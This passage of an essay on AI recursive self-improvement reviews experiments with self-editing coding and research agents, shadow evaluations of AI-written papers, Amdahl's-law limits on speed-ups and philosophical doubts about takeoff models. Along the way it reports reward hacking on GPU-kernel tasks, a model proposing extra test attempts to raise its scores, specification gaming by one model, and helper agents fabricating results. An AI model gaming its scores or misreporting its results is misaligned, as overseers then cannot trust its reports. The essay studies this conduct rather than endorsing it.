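A score can also rise because the agent adapts to the particular tasks in the loop. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* by building a loop with no task scores. In each generation of their system, ELITE, a language model proposes seven improvements to the current agent and builds each one separately. Automatic checks remove versions that don't run properly. The model then reads the code of the remaining versions and writes one new agent, combining the compatible changes. For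 example, one version reported when a command failed and another could read very long outputs, and the combined agent did both.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with their own runs of the Darwin and Huxley systems, which used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide the search. All three systems started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the base model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

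| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time for the search | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 5 hours | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the Darwin system gained 26.7 points at about $1.70 a point, and ELITE gained 25.6 points at about $0.30 a point. The Darwin system's agents did no better than the starting agent on SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot, so they had become much better at the 60 tasks that guided the search but hardly any better at programming in general. ELITE's gains partly carried over, with 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot.

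A variant of ELITE supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues tested the seven versions on SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the highest scorer instead of combining them. The final agent scored 91.7 percent on that benchmark, higher than any system in the table, but did worse than the normal ELITE on the other two benchmarks. They ran this variant only once, so the exact differences may not mean much.

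ELITE's loop had no evidence about which changes worked, so its judgments had to come from what the base model had already learned about good code and good coding agents. A loop like this may be able to bring a simple scaffold up to the standard of known designs but improve it little beyond that.

### Eight days of editing a research agent

The experiment closest to AI research itself is AIDE², by the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with a simple agent that improves a piece of code by trying one change after another and measuring the result. Its tasks included training small AI models, solving hard optimization puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents. A second agent rewrote the first one's code and tested each new version on the same tasks. Each task had a fixed budget, so a new version couldn't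 win by using more resources.

The researchers also let the agent see one score while it worked on a task, but the loop kept or rejected each rewrite based on its results on hidden data. Among the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to be graded, about a quarter had beaten the current agent on the visible scores. A loop that used those scores could have accepted them.

Over eight days the editing agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop accepted seven. The grade on hidden data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites.

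Srikanth and colleagues then tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After proposal 47 | After proposal 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests), contest score | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions), average percentile | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| FML-Bench (research code), average improvement in percent | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
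| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting), gain in forecast skill | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four. It clearly beat the human-built agent on the programming contests and was about level with it on the research code. The weather result, though striking, comes from one task with three attempts. The evolved agents found nearly the same solution every time, while each of the other two found a comparable one at most once. This is good evidence that the evolved agents searched more reliably on a kind of problem that never appeared in the loop.

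The edits were sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best attempt so far and included the full history of its work in each request to the base model. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, and when it gets stuck, it continues from its best solution with a different strategy. It also replaces the full history with a short summary, which made requests 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a typical run, so the same budget pays for more attempts. Shortening an already short history further can't save nearly as much.

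The evolved agents also did less reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small programs for graphics chips. Each agent saw how fast its program ran in isolation, and the researchers then used the program in training a real model. They counted it as reward hacking if more than half of the speed-up vanished or the program crashed during training. The rate fell from 55 percent for the starting agent to 39 percent midway and 32 percent at the end, compared with 39 percent for the human-built agent.

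This is a fall from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases. The definition covers honest failures as well as cheating, since a program can be fast in one setting and slow in another without any trick. One of the accepted rewrites also added a standing reminder that hidden tests would follow and that the agent should prefer robust solutions, which might explain part of the change. Still, selecting for a score could easily have produced an agent that tries to raise its score without doing the task better, and that didn't happen here. In one task, the agent even repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test failed.

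### Do later rounds gain more or less?

Improvements came more slowly as the main AIDE² run went on, whereas in a takeoff they would come faster. The loop accepted two rewrites within its first six proposals. The next five took 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 proposals, and none of the last 14 proposals was accepted. Gains on the unseen benchmarks slowed too. The first five of the seven accepted rewrites, all found by proposal 47, account for essentially all of the gain on three benchmarks and about 70 percent of it on the programming contests.

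Ren and colleagues traced one ELITE run in similar detail. The starting agent solved 36 of the 60 tasks, and the first accepted update raised this to 49. Four more updates, two of which made the agent worse, brought it to 52. Some slowdown is inevitable when few tasks are left, but the gains also shrank as a share of the unsolved tasks, from 13 of 24 for the first update to 3 of 11 for the next four combined.

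A big first jump followed by small steps doesn't occur from every starting point. When Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 as the base model, the score went from 43 tasks to 44 after the first accepted update, 48 after the third and 50 after the sixth. The established scaffold may have already contained the easy improvements.

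A simpler kind of loop leaves the agent unchanged and has it revise its own answers. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The rate of improvement collapsed right after the first attempt in pilot runs, but shrank more gradually in the main experiment. With Claude Sonnet, the average share of tests that the best attempt passed rose by 15.6 percentage points with the first revision, 6.8 with the second and 2.9 with the third. With the weaker Claude Haiku, it rose by 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points.

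Part of this decline is an artefact, because a solved problem can't improve and counts as a gain of zero. Among problems that could still improve, a Sonnet revision helped 42 percent of the time at first, then 36 percent and then 22 percent. This decline is gentler, and even it might occur because the problems left after the agent solves the easy ones are harder. The researchers also examined 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, where the amount of changed code usually fell from one saved version to the next. It fell in much the same way when people programmed without AI.

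All these curves call for caution. If a score can't exceed 100 percent, the gains can't add up to more than the distance to 100, so they must eventually shrink towards zero, even for an agent in the middle of a takeoff. A benchmark without a maximum score avoids this problem. So does measuring the time or compute an agent needs to reach a fixed result, because that can keep halving. The growth models require this measurement of time or compute, but none of these experiments reports it for each round.

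### Is the new agent a better improver?

Self-improvement can compound only if the improved agent is better at making the next improvement. Higher scores don't establish this, because an agent might become better at fixing ordinary bugs without becoming any better at redesigning agents.

The direct test is to have the old agent and the new agent each improve a copy of the same third agent, with the same base model, number of edits and budget. Researchers would then score the two edited copies on a hidden set of tasks to see which agent's edits had produced the better one. Each side would need many runs because luck plays a large part in the results. If the new agent won, researchers could repeat the test with its successor to see whether the advantage was growing.

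Srikanth and colleagues ran something close to this, which they call an "ignition test". It was needed because the human-built agent had written all 99 proposals in the main AIDE² run. The evolving agent never did any of the editing itself, so that run wasn't fully recursive. For the ignition test, the agent from proposal 47 did the editing in three new runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent did it in three others. Both sets of runs started from the same code.

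The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved editor and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved editor's average came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built editor. If that difference were real, it would mean that the evolved editor improves agents about twice as fast, which is the kind of effect that could drive a takeoff. But the researchers call the test inconclusive because results varied too much across the three runs of each editor, and more runs would have been too expensive. They also compared the evolved editor only with the human-built agent that had done the earlier editing, not with the simple agent it had descended from.

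"Darwin Gödel Machine" reports a related comparison. The system ended with lower scores when the starting agent did all the editing than when improved agents edited themselves. This suggests that the better agents were also better editors. However, the experiment compares the outcomes of whole searches, and the Terminal-Bench retests show that the best score from a search can be unreliable.

In the Huxley version, the performance of an agent's descendants doesn't isolate its editing ability. Descendants inherit the agent's code, so they can score well because they started from a good design, even if the agent is a poor editor. Isolating editing ability requires a comparison that keeps the starting code the same and changes only the editor. ELITE's published experiments don't include such a comparison. In SIFT, a separate and usually stronger model writes the edits and stays the same throughout,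 so higher scores for its coding agents don't necessarily mean better editing.

### Changing the base model

All these agents keep the base model they started with, but a better scaffold can make up for a weaker model on some tasks. With $20 for each attempt, Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast Google model, scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench inside the final AIDE² scaffold. Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1,796 inside the starting scaffold. On other tasks, a strong model has less need of a better scaffold. Fable 5 did about equally well on MLE-Bench in either one.

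Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that an agent whose scaffold has improved a great deal since its last safety assessment might go unexamined. AI companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but they mostly schedule new assessments around training.

A scaffold edit changes how an agent uses its base model, while training changes what the model can do without help. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, built a loop that includes training. Their method, MASS, begins with an open Qwen model of 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and has two stages:

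1. The model writes a plan for dividing a research task among several copies of itself, with a role for each copy and rules for what it should report. The copies carry out the plan. The same model compares the result with its best one so far and revises the plan.
2. The copies carry out the best plans many times, and the model ranks the results. Lee and colleagues then train the model on records of the best attempts, with the plan removed from the instructions. The model learns to organise the work in this way without needing the plan.

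The trained model then goes back to the first stage. After one cycle, outside judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) rated its work above the original model's in 53.9 percent of comparisons on three new research tasks. After the second cycle, they rated the newest model's work above its immediate predecessor's in 60.8 percent. The second gain was larger than the first, unlike in the main AIDE² run, but two cycles and three tasks are too few to establish a trend. Gains on public benchmarks were mostly modest. On ScienceAgentBench, for example, the score rose from 28.7 to 31.8 percent over both cycles.

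Lee and colleagues also came close to comparing an old improver with a new one. They had the original model carry out both its own plans and plans written by the model after one cycle. The newer model's plans won 64 percent of the time. Since the same model carried out both sets, better execution can't explain the difference. This is clearer evidence of a better improver than the AIDE² test provides, but only for planning, which is a narrower skill. Eight of the 12 tasks were also used in training, so the newer model may have learned good plans for those tasks in particular.

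The model's judgment improved too. It agreed with the outside judges 73 percent of the time at the start, 91 percent after one cycle and 93 percent after two. The model improved the examples it learned from, but people wrote the training program and chose its settings, and the model never changed either.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents, each running on a different frontier model, the same open base model from Nvidia to train into an assistant. The agents chose the training data and wrote the training code themselves. Each had six days, up to 1,000 AI chip-hours, and $300 for its own use of AI. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. On a typical benchmark, its model closed 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the assistant that Nvidia had made from it.

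In a second round, the agents had three more days and could use votes from people who had tried their models. Eight of the ten improved their models' standing with users, after adjusting for length and formatting. The median benchmark gain was only 2 percent of the gap. One model's score on a test of willingness to help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

These experiments show that agents can carry out a real stage of model development and respond to feedback on the result. They don't show recursive self-improvement, because none of the ten trained models went on to train another. GPT-6 Astra had more information in the second round than in the first, but was otherwise just as good a trainer. For recursive self-improvement, the agents would have to train a model strong enough to take over their job, which would need far more than 1,000 chip-hours.

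### What a small loop leaves out

A generation in these loops takes much less time than a new frontier model does. A proposal in AIDE² took about two hours on average, and a generation of ELITE took about half an hour. MASS and RSI Arena do train a model, but both start with a pretrained one. None of these experiments covers a whole generation of a frontier model.

A frozen base model may limit what any scaffold can achieve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools extend what the hands can do, but they don't make them more skilful. The researchers present this as a plausible assumption, which it is. Even if it is right, it doesn't establish how high the limit is, and an agent might make a great deal of progress before reaching it.

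Adding more copies of a model may not help much either. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 attempts at each of their 55 problems, using two Claude models and different instructions. Every attempt failed on some problems, and at least half failed on 23 of the 55, so a majority vote would have failed on those 23 too. Models from different companies might have more varied weaknesses, but the researchers didn't test that.

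One proposed experiment would show how much a scaffold can improve a frozen model's performance. One version of the agent would have no tools, a second could run tests, a third could also search through code, and a fourth could write new tools and keep them for later rounds. Every version would attempt the same problems many times and continue for the full number of rounds even after a success. If the more advanced scaffolds solved problems that the simpler ones never did, they would have extended what the model can do, but if they only solved the same problems sooner, they would have made it faster. Nobody had run this experiment when it was proposed.

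People also decide what counts as an improvement. In AIDE², the editing agent could rewrite almost everything about the research agent, but not the rule for accepting a rewrite. Fu and colleagues blocked all changes to their testing code because the model looking for weaknesses in their agents sometimes proposed giving the agents more time or more attempts on the tests. That would have raised the scores without making the agents any better.

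An AI company trying to automate its research would face a harder version of this problem, because no quick automatic test can measure whether an agent has chosen a good question to work on.

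## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

In a test of a single research step, researchers give an AI one piece of AI research and compare its score with what people or simpler methods achieve on the same task. Unlike a self-editing agent, the AI does not inherit the improvements it makes.

RE-Bench, by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, set the pattern for these tests. Human experts and AI agents work on the same seven engineering problems from machine-learning research under time limits, and a program scores the results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on AI research tasks when time was short, but worse when there was plenty of it. This is probably because agents write code very quickly, while people need a few hours to understand a problem but then keep improving. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning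 papers from scratch, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27 percent on a set of papers on which people scored 41 percent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the company's automated research tasks. Anthropic skipped those tasks for Mythos 5.1 because the results now matter little to its safety decisions.

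*EvalResearchBench* (2026) isolates another step of AI research, building a test for other AI models. Each agent gets three hours and $100 worth of its own computation. Its test has to measure thirteen models, nine of which stay hidden until the agent has submitted the test. The benchmark compares each test with a random sample of 120 questions from public sources, since an agent that can't beat such a sample has contributed little.

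### Making training code faster

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude gets some code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. *When AI builds itself* gives Anthropic's own figures for the test. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

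If the original code took 52 minutes to run, Mythos Preview's version would take one minute and the human's would take 13. The test measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast the work was done, so it doesn't show that Claude does research 13 times as fast as a person. A person with a few more days would presumably get well past a fourfold speedup.

Anthropic also warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training. It depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and developers have already worked extensively on the code behind frontier models. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

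A similar test, described in the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, shows how much the starting point matters. The task was to speed up the training of a small image-recognition network while keeping its accuracy at or above 94 percent. The fastest known solution took 1.98 seconds on one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on it, so the testers let them start from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 did better, but according to the post's title it also engaged in "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking.

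### Six days on an unpublished question

Much of AI research is less well defined than making code faster, and it is harder to test because no program can score it. Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences and waited for the reviews, but those reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

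Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They had an AI agent work on the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't have found the answers online. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

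One question was whether a language model's "personas", such as a tendency to be formal or cautious, can be measured as positions in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when a model became less accurate on new data, without using the correct answers.

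The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 in prepaid credit for using the model, more credit for running experiments on rented chips, its own computer and full access to the web. They could delegate work to copies of themselves and ask several AI reviewers for comments. The researchers originally gave them five days, then added a sixth when both agents submitted papers that their own reviewer had rejected. They also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite.

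Both papers failed. The persona paper got 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the alarm paper got 1, a "strong reject".

The engineering went well. The agents read the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team, since 9 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones, and each found something of minor interest in the results. The main agent was also honest, and it caught all five cases in which helper agents made up or misrepresented results.

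The agents' problems began when their first experiments gave poor results. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then concluded that no alarm using the model's internal workings could do better than simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts can't show that nothing will work. The agent instead proposed a simpler alarm, which scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

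Feedback didn't fix the problems in either project. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, saw the hypotheses get "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. Neither agent started over, though both had enough time and money to do so. They left more than half of their API credit unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection. They also forgot instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

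Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check that the problems weren't specific to one model or scaffold. This agent did find a real dataset, but otherwise it failed in much the same way, with experiments that were too small and no new contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing.

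The sample was only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written them. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The team discloses this, along with the reviews and many of the agents' records. I don't think bias explains scores this low, especially since the criticisms are so specific, but it could affect how the team interprets the failures. Its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or just the ability to abandon an idea.

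A stronger model might also have done better. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5 as a researcher, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. But after some trial runs they asked it to improve the scaffold once, a step that self-editing agents repeat. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and fixed none of the basic problems.

### What an automatic score changes

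The finding that an agent can make code 52 times as fast is compatible with the finding that an agent can't write a passable paper. When Claude speeds up training code, every attempt gets a numerical score. A bad idea wastes a few minutes, and the agent can drop it without understanding why it failed. Small gains add up, and the agent doesn't have to decide what counts as one.

The agents in the shadow evaluations had to make that decision themselves. An experiment may fail because the idea is wrong or because the experiment was too small, and one of the ten faults a reviewer lists may be fatal while the other nine are trivial. The agents treated all the faults as about equally serious, and they had no number to check that judgment against.

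Another Anthropic experiment helps to separate the effect of having a score from the other differences between the two tasks. Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They chose their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but they had a score to aim for. It measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, compared with about 23 percent for two human researchers in roughly a week.

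The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the humans, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Still, it suggests that agents can handle a long project and choose their own methods as long as they have a reliable measure of progress.

METR found the same division within a single model, so it can't be explained by one test having used a better Claude than the other. In the outside tests that Anthropic published with the Mythos 5.1 system card, METR rated the model's performance as particularly impressive on a version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly. On Sunlight, a task requiring open-ended research and a written report, the model performed below expert level. METR adds that Anthropic may have trained the model specifically for tasks like the contest. If so, part of the lead on scored tasks comes from practice, and companies can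 provide much more practice on tasks that a program can score.

Larger tests of open-ended work exist, but outside AI research. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Kim and colleagues had nine agents each write follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each of the 135 results for integrity, completeness and scientific quality. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 passed the integrity check, which includes whether the reported numbers match the recorded ones, and that none passed all three checks. Failing a single criterion means failing the whole check, so a paper that failed might still contain good work.

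Judgment also appears to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with what the human had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and its best model in April 2026 won 64 percent.

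But these were moments when the human had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the human had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. If both figures are taken at face value, Claude would beat the human more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. The trend is still worth watching because the test measures an ability that the shadow evaluations found lacking.

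### If one step becomes fifty times faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent writing and optimizing code and half on everything else. If AI makes the coding work 50 times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, the coding takes one day and the rest still takes 50. The project now takes 51 days, so it is about 1.96 times as fast.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes

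1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. The next table shows what this means for different shares.

| Share of the time the step used to take | Whole project if the step is 50 times as fast | Whole project if the step takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 50 percent | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 4.6 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 8.5 | 10 |
| 95 percent | 14.5 | 20 |
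| 99 percent | 34 | 100 |

If the next AI sped up the same step by another factor of 50, the total would fall only from 51 days to just over 50. A loop that improves only that step would stall, as the growth spurts do in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, with human review becoming the new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. The company then gave Claude some of the reviewing. It estimates that an automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

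Anthropic argues that acceleration would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgment, because people would spend their time setting directions, a small part of the work, and Claude would do the rest. The table supports a very large speed-up, but not one that keeps compounding. If setting directions takes 5 percent of the time, a 50-fold speed-up of everything else makes research 14.5 times as fast. But as long as people do that 5 percent at their old speed, the overall speed-up can never exceed 20-fold. For research to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking, which would require AI to develop the research judgment it lacks in Anthropic's scenario.

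Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing research in the same way, and they might not. Suppose a researcher spends a day choosing each idea and a day testing it, and one idea in ten works. A success then takes 20 days on average. If tests become 50 times as fast, a success takes 10.2 days, the same 1.96-fold speedup as before. But the researcher could now stop choosing carefully and test whatever an AI suggests. Even if only one in a hundred of those ideas works, a success would take two days on average, a tenth of the original time. With the slower tests, this approach would have taken 100 days per success.

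Trial and error can therefore replace some judgment, but this requires a test that reliably recognises success and enough compute to run ten times as many experiments. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked such a test. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. METR tentatively thinks that in a significant part of the work, feedback is sparser and takes more resources to get than in the usual tests. If METR is wrong, today's agents are much closer to automating AI research than the rejection of two papers suggests.

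### How the steps fit together

Testing each step of a research project separately and multiplying the success rates doesn't reliably predict how often the whole project will succeed, because the steps affect each other. Suppose a project has five steps, and in separate tests an agent gets each one right 80 percent of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, it succeeds only 33 percent of the time. If later steps expose earlier mistakes, it could succeed far more often. Both effects appeared in the shadow evaluations. The main agents caught every false result from their helpers, but a few undersized experiments on the first day determined the direction of all later work. Testing only how well the agents run experiments or write papers would not have shown this.

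The interaction also occurs at the level of a whole company. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is close to the example's 1.96 only by coincidence, since many combinations of fast and slow steps would give the same total. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR also cautioned that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely on its own. We could not have learned either of these things about Anthropic from a score on a separate task.

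A test of one step also can't show whether gains compound. The rise from 3 to 52 on Anthropic's training-code task covers several generations of Claude, but people, chips and data also went into each generation, and the test doesn't separate their contributions from Claude's. The same rise could have happened without Claude writing any of Anthropic's code. To tell whether gains compound, we would need to know how much each model helped to build the next one, and whether that help is growing. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, finds that no one in the industry systematically reports how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI produced.

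## What these methods can and cannot establish

Until companies publish such records, outsiders have to work with imagined companies, equations, small agents and scores on separate tasks. There are two general reasons to doubt that any of these could show how a takeoff would go. First, a model returns only what its maker assumed. Second, a takeoff would lie outside all existing data and depend on discoveries that nobody can foresee.

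### What a model adds to its assumptions

In *On Thought Experiments*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2004) argues that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in the form of a story. Anything we learn from it about the world comes from its premises, some of which may be unstated.

In Norton's example, a rod is cut out of a metal plate, so it exactly fits the slot left behind. The rod then flies towards the slot at an angle. According to special relativity, moving objects shrink in the direction of their motion. Seen from the plate, the rod has shrunk, so it passes through. Seen from the rod, the slot is moving and has shrunk, so the rod can't pass through. These conclusions contradict each other. The mistake is the hidden premise that the two views are the same except that the rod and slot swap roles. The rod and slot are parallel when seen from the plate, but tilted relative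 to each other when seen from the rod, which lets the rod through.

The slow-corporation argument rests on a premise of the same kind, that its two comparisons are symmetrical. The wheat objection disputes this. Somebody has to find out whether the premise is true, and imagining the three companies more vividly won't do that.

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, extends Norton's view to simulations. A program that simulates a fluid carries out a very long deduction from equations and starting values, without observing the fluid. Similarly, a modeller can run a takeoff simulation ten thousand times with different inputs and learn nothing new about r. The resulting range of dates reflects only the spread of the modeller's guesses about those inputs, though it may look like a measurement with an error bar.

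People do such calculations anyway because they don't know everything that follows from what they believe. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is a well-known example. Squares of two colours on a chessboard represent people who each have a preference about their neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), Schelling found that even a mild preference for similar neighbours led to a fully segregated board. Takeoff models have produced surprises too, such as Ord's result that a singularity is impossible if each round of self-improvement has a minimum length.

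A derivation can also refute a claim that something must always happen, because one coherent exception is enough. Jones's equation provides an exception to the claim that full automation of AI research must produce an explosion. When λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, AI does all the research and its growth rate still falls. Nobody has to show that real research has these values. Swapping the two values refutes the opposite claim, that progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A critic could reject both refutations by arguing that no real research could follow the equation, but would have to explain why.

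However, few careful people claim that an outcome must happen or can't happen. Most of the dispute is about which outcomes are likely, and a simulation can show that only if its inputs are true.

Writing a model as a program at least makes its inputs easier to find. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, recommend simulation to philosophers partly because coding a model instils good habits of thought. For example, niplav had to specify in the program how much more widely a smarter AI searches, a detail an essay could have omitted. Readers can therefore discover that the late jumps depend on that choice.

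### Where the credibility comes from

A simulation can be more trustworthy than an experiment when it is built on a well-tested theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simulated solar system, which represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could. The equations in that simulation come from one of the best-tested theories in science. The philosopher Eric Winsberg observes that scientists typically start a simulation from an accepted theory and use it where data are sparse. Data on AI takeoff are sparse too, but takeoff models have no accepted theory to start from. Jones's equation summarises how productive research has been in economies run by humans, and its users hope that it also holds for AI.

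How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Wendy Parker, another philosopher of simulation, points out that a detailed numerical prediction may need stricter justification than a claim about how a class of systems generally behaves. A model could be good enough to show that scarce computing power might stop a takeoff, yet useless for predicting when one would happen.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the equations describe the world well enough. One way to verify a simulation is to rerun it with finer steps and see whether the result stops changing. This would be worth trying on niplav's landscapes, since the coarse grid may cause some of the sudden jumps. Validation normally means comparing the output with observations, but nobody has observed a takeoff. Modellers can still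 validate parts of a simulation, for example by checking its returns to research against the history of computer chess.

A simulation can't show the effect of something its builders left out. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* makes this point about AI systems that practise in simulated worlds, but it applies to takeoff models too. Engineers who don't know that fuel can slosh in a tank and push a rocket off course will leave the sloshing out of their simulator, and the simulated rocket will stay on course. The self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion simulated miles by 2021, but it could build a realistic simulator only because it had collected data on real roads. Someone modelling an AI company could easily have overlooked human code review, the bottleneck that Anthropic ran into.

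Experiments have a version of the same problem. Frigg and Reiss point out in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that most experiments study a stand-in. Researchers expose mice to cigarette smoke to learn about cancer in people, and put a model wing in a wind tunnel to learn about an aeroplane. Once they establish what happened to the stand-in, they still have to argue that the result carries over. A coding agent that gets better scaffolds over eight days is a stand-in for an AI company. Weco's records may be excellent evidence about the agent, but researchers would need a separate argument to apply the results to the company.

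A simulation can surprise us, as Schelling's did, but only with the consequences of its premises. An experiment has the advantage that it can reveal that a premise is false. For example, Fu and colleagues had to block proposals to give the agents extra attempts at the test, a possibility that no equation for takeoff includes.

### Forecasting progress without forecasting discoveries

Nobody can describe a future discovery in full detail without already having made it. Forecasting is even harder when the discoverer is a machine much smarter than the forecaster. In a 2010 review quoted by Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg found a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that building such a model seemed to require an understanding of superhuman minds in general, "or at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates".

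We can often know a rate or a threshold without knowing the events behind it. Chip companies planned around Moore's law for decades before anyone knew how the later chips would work. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. Yudkowsky hopes for the same sort of knowledge about self-improving AI. We shouldn't expect to calculate its exact path, but we might work out whether its improvements would multiply or die away.

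Forecasting from a measured rate of progress works best when the total is made up of many small contributions. Suppose a year's progress depends on 100 independent ideas, each with an even chance of working. Between 40 and 60 of them will work in about 96 percent of years, so a forecaster who understands none of the ideas can still predict the total well. If the year depends on one big idea, the forecaster can do no better than chance. AI research has had both kinds of progress. A big idea might also change the rate itself, as a method of learning from very few examples could. A forecast based on a measured rate is therefore conditional on research continuing to produce progress as it has, and this condition matters more the further ahead we forecast.

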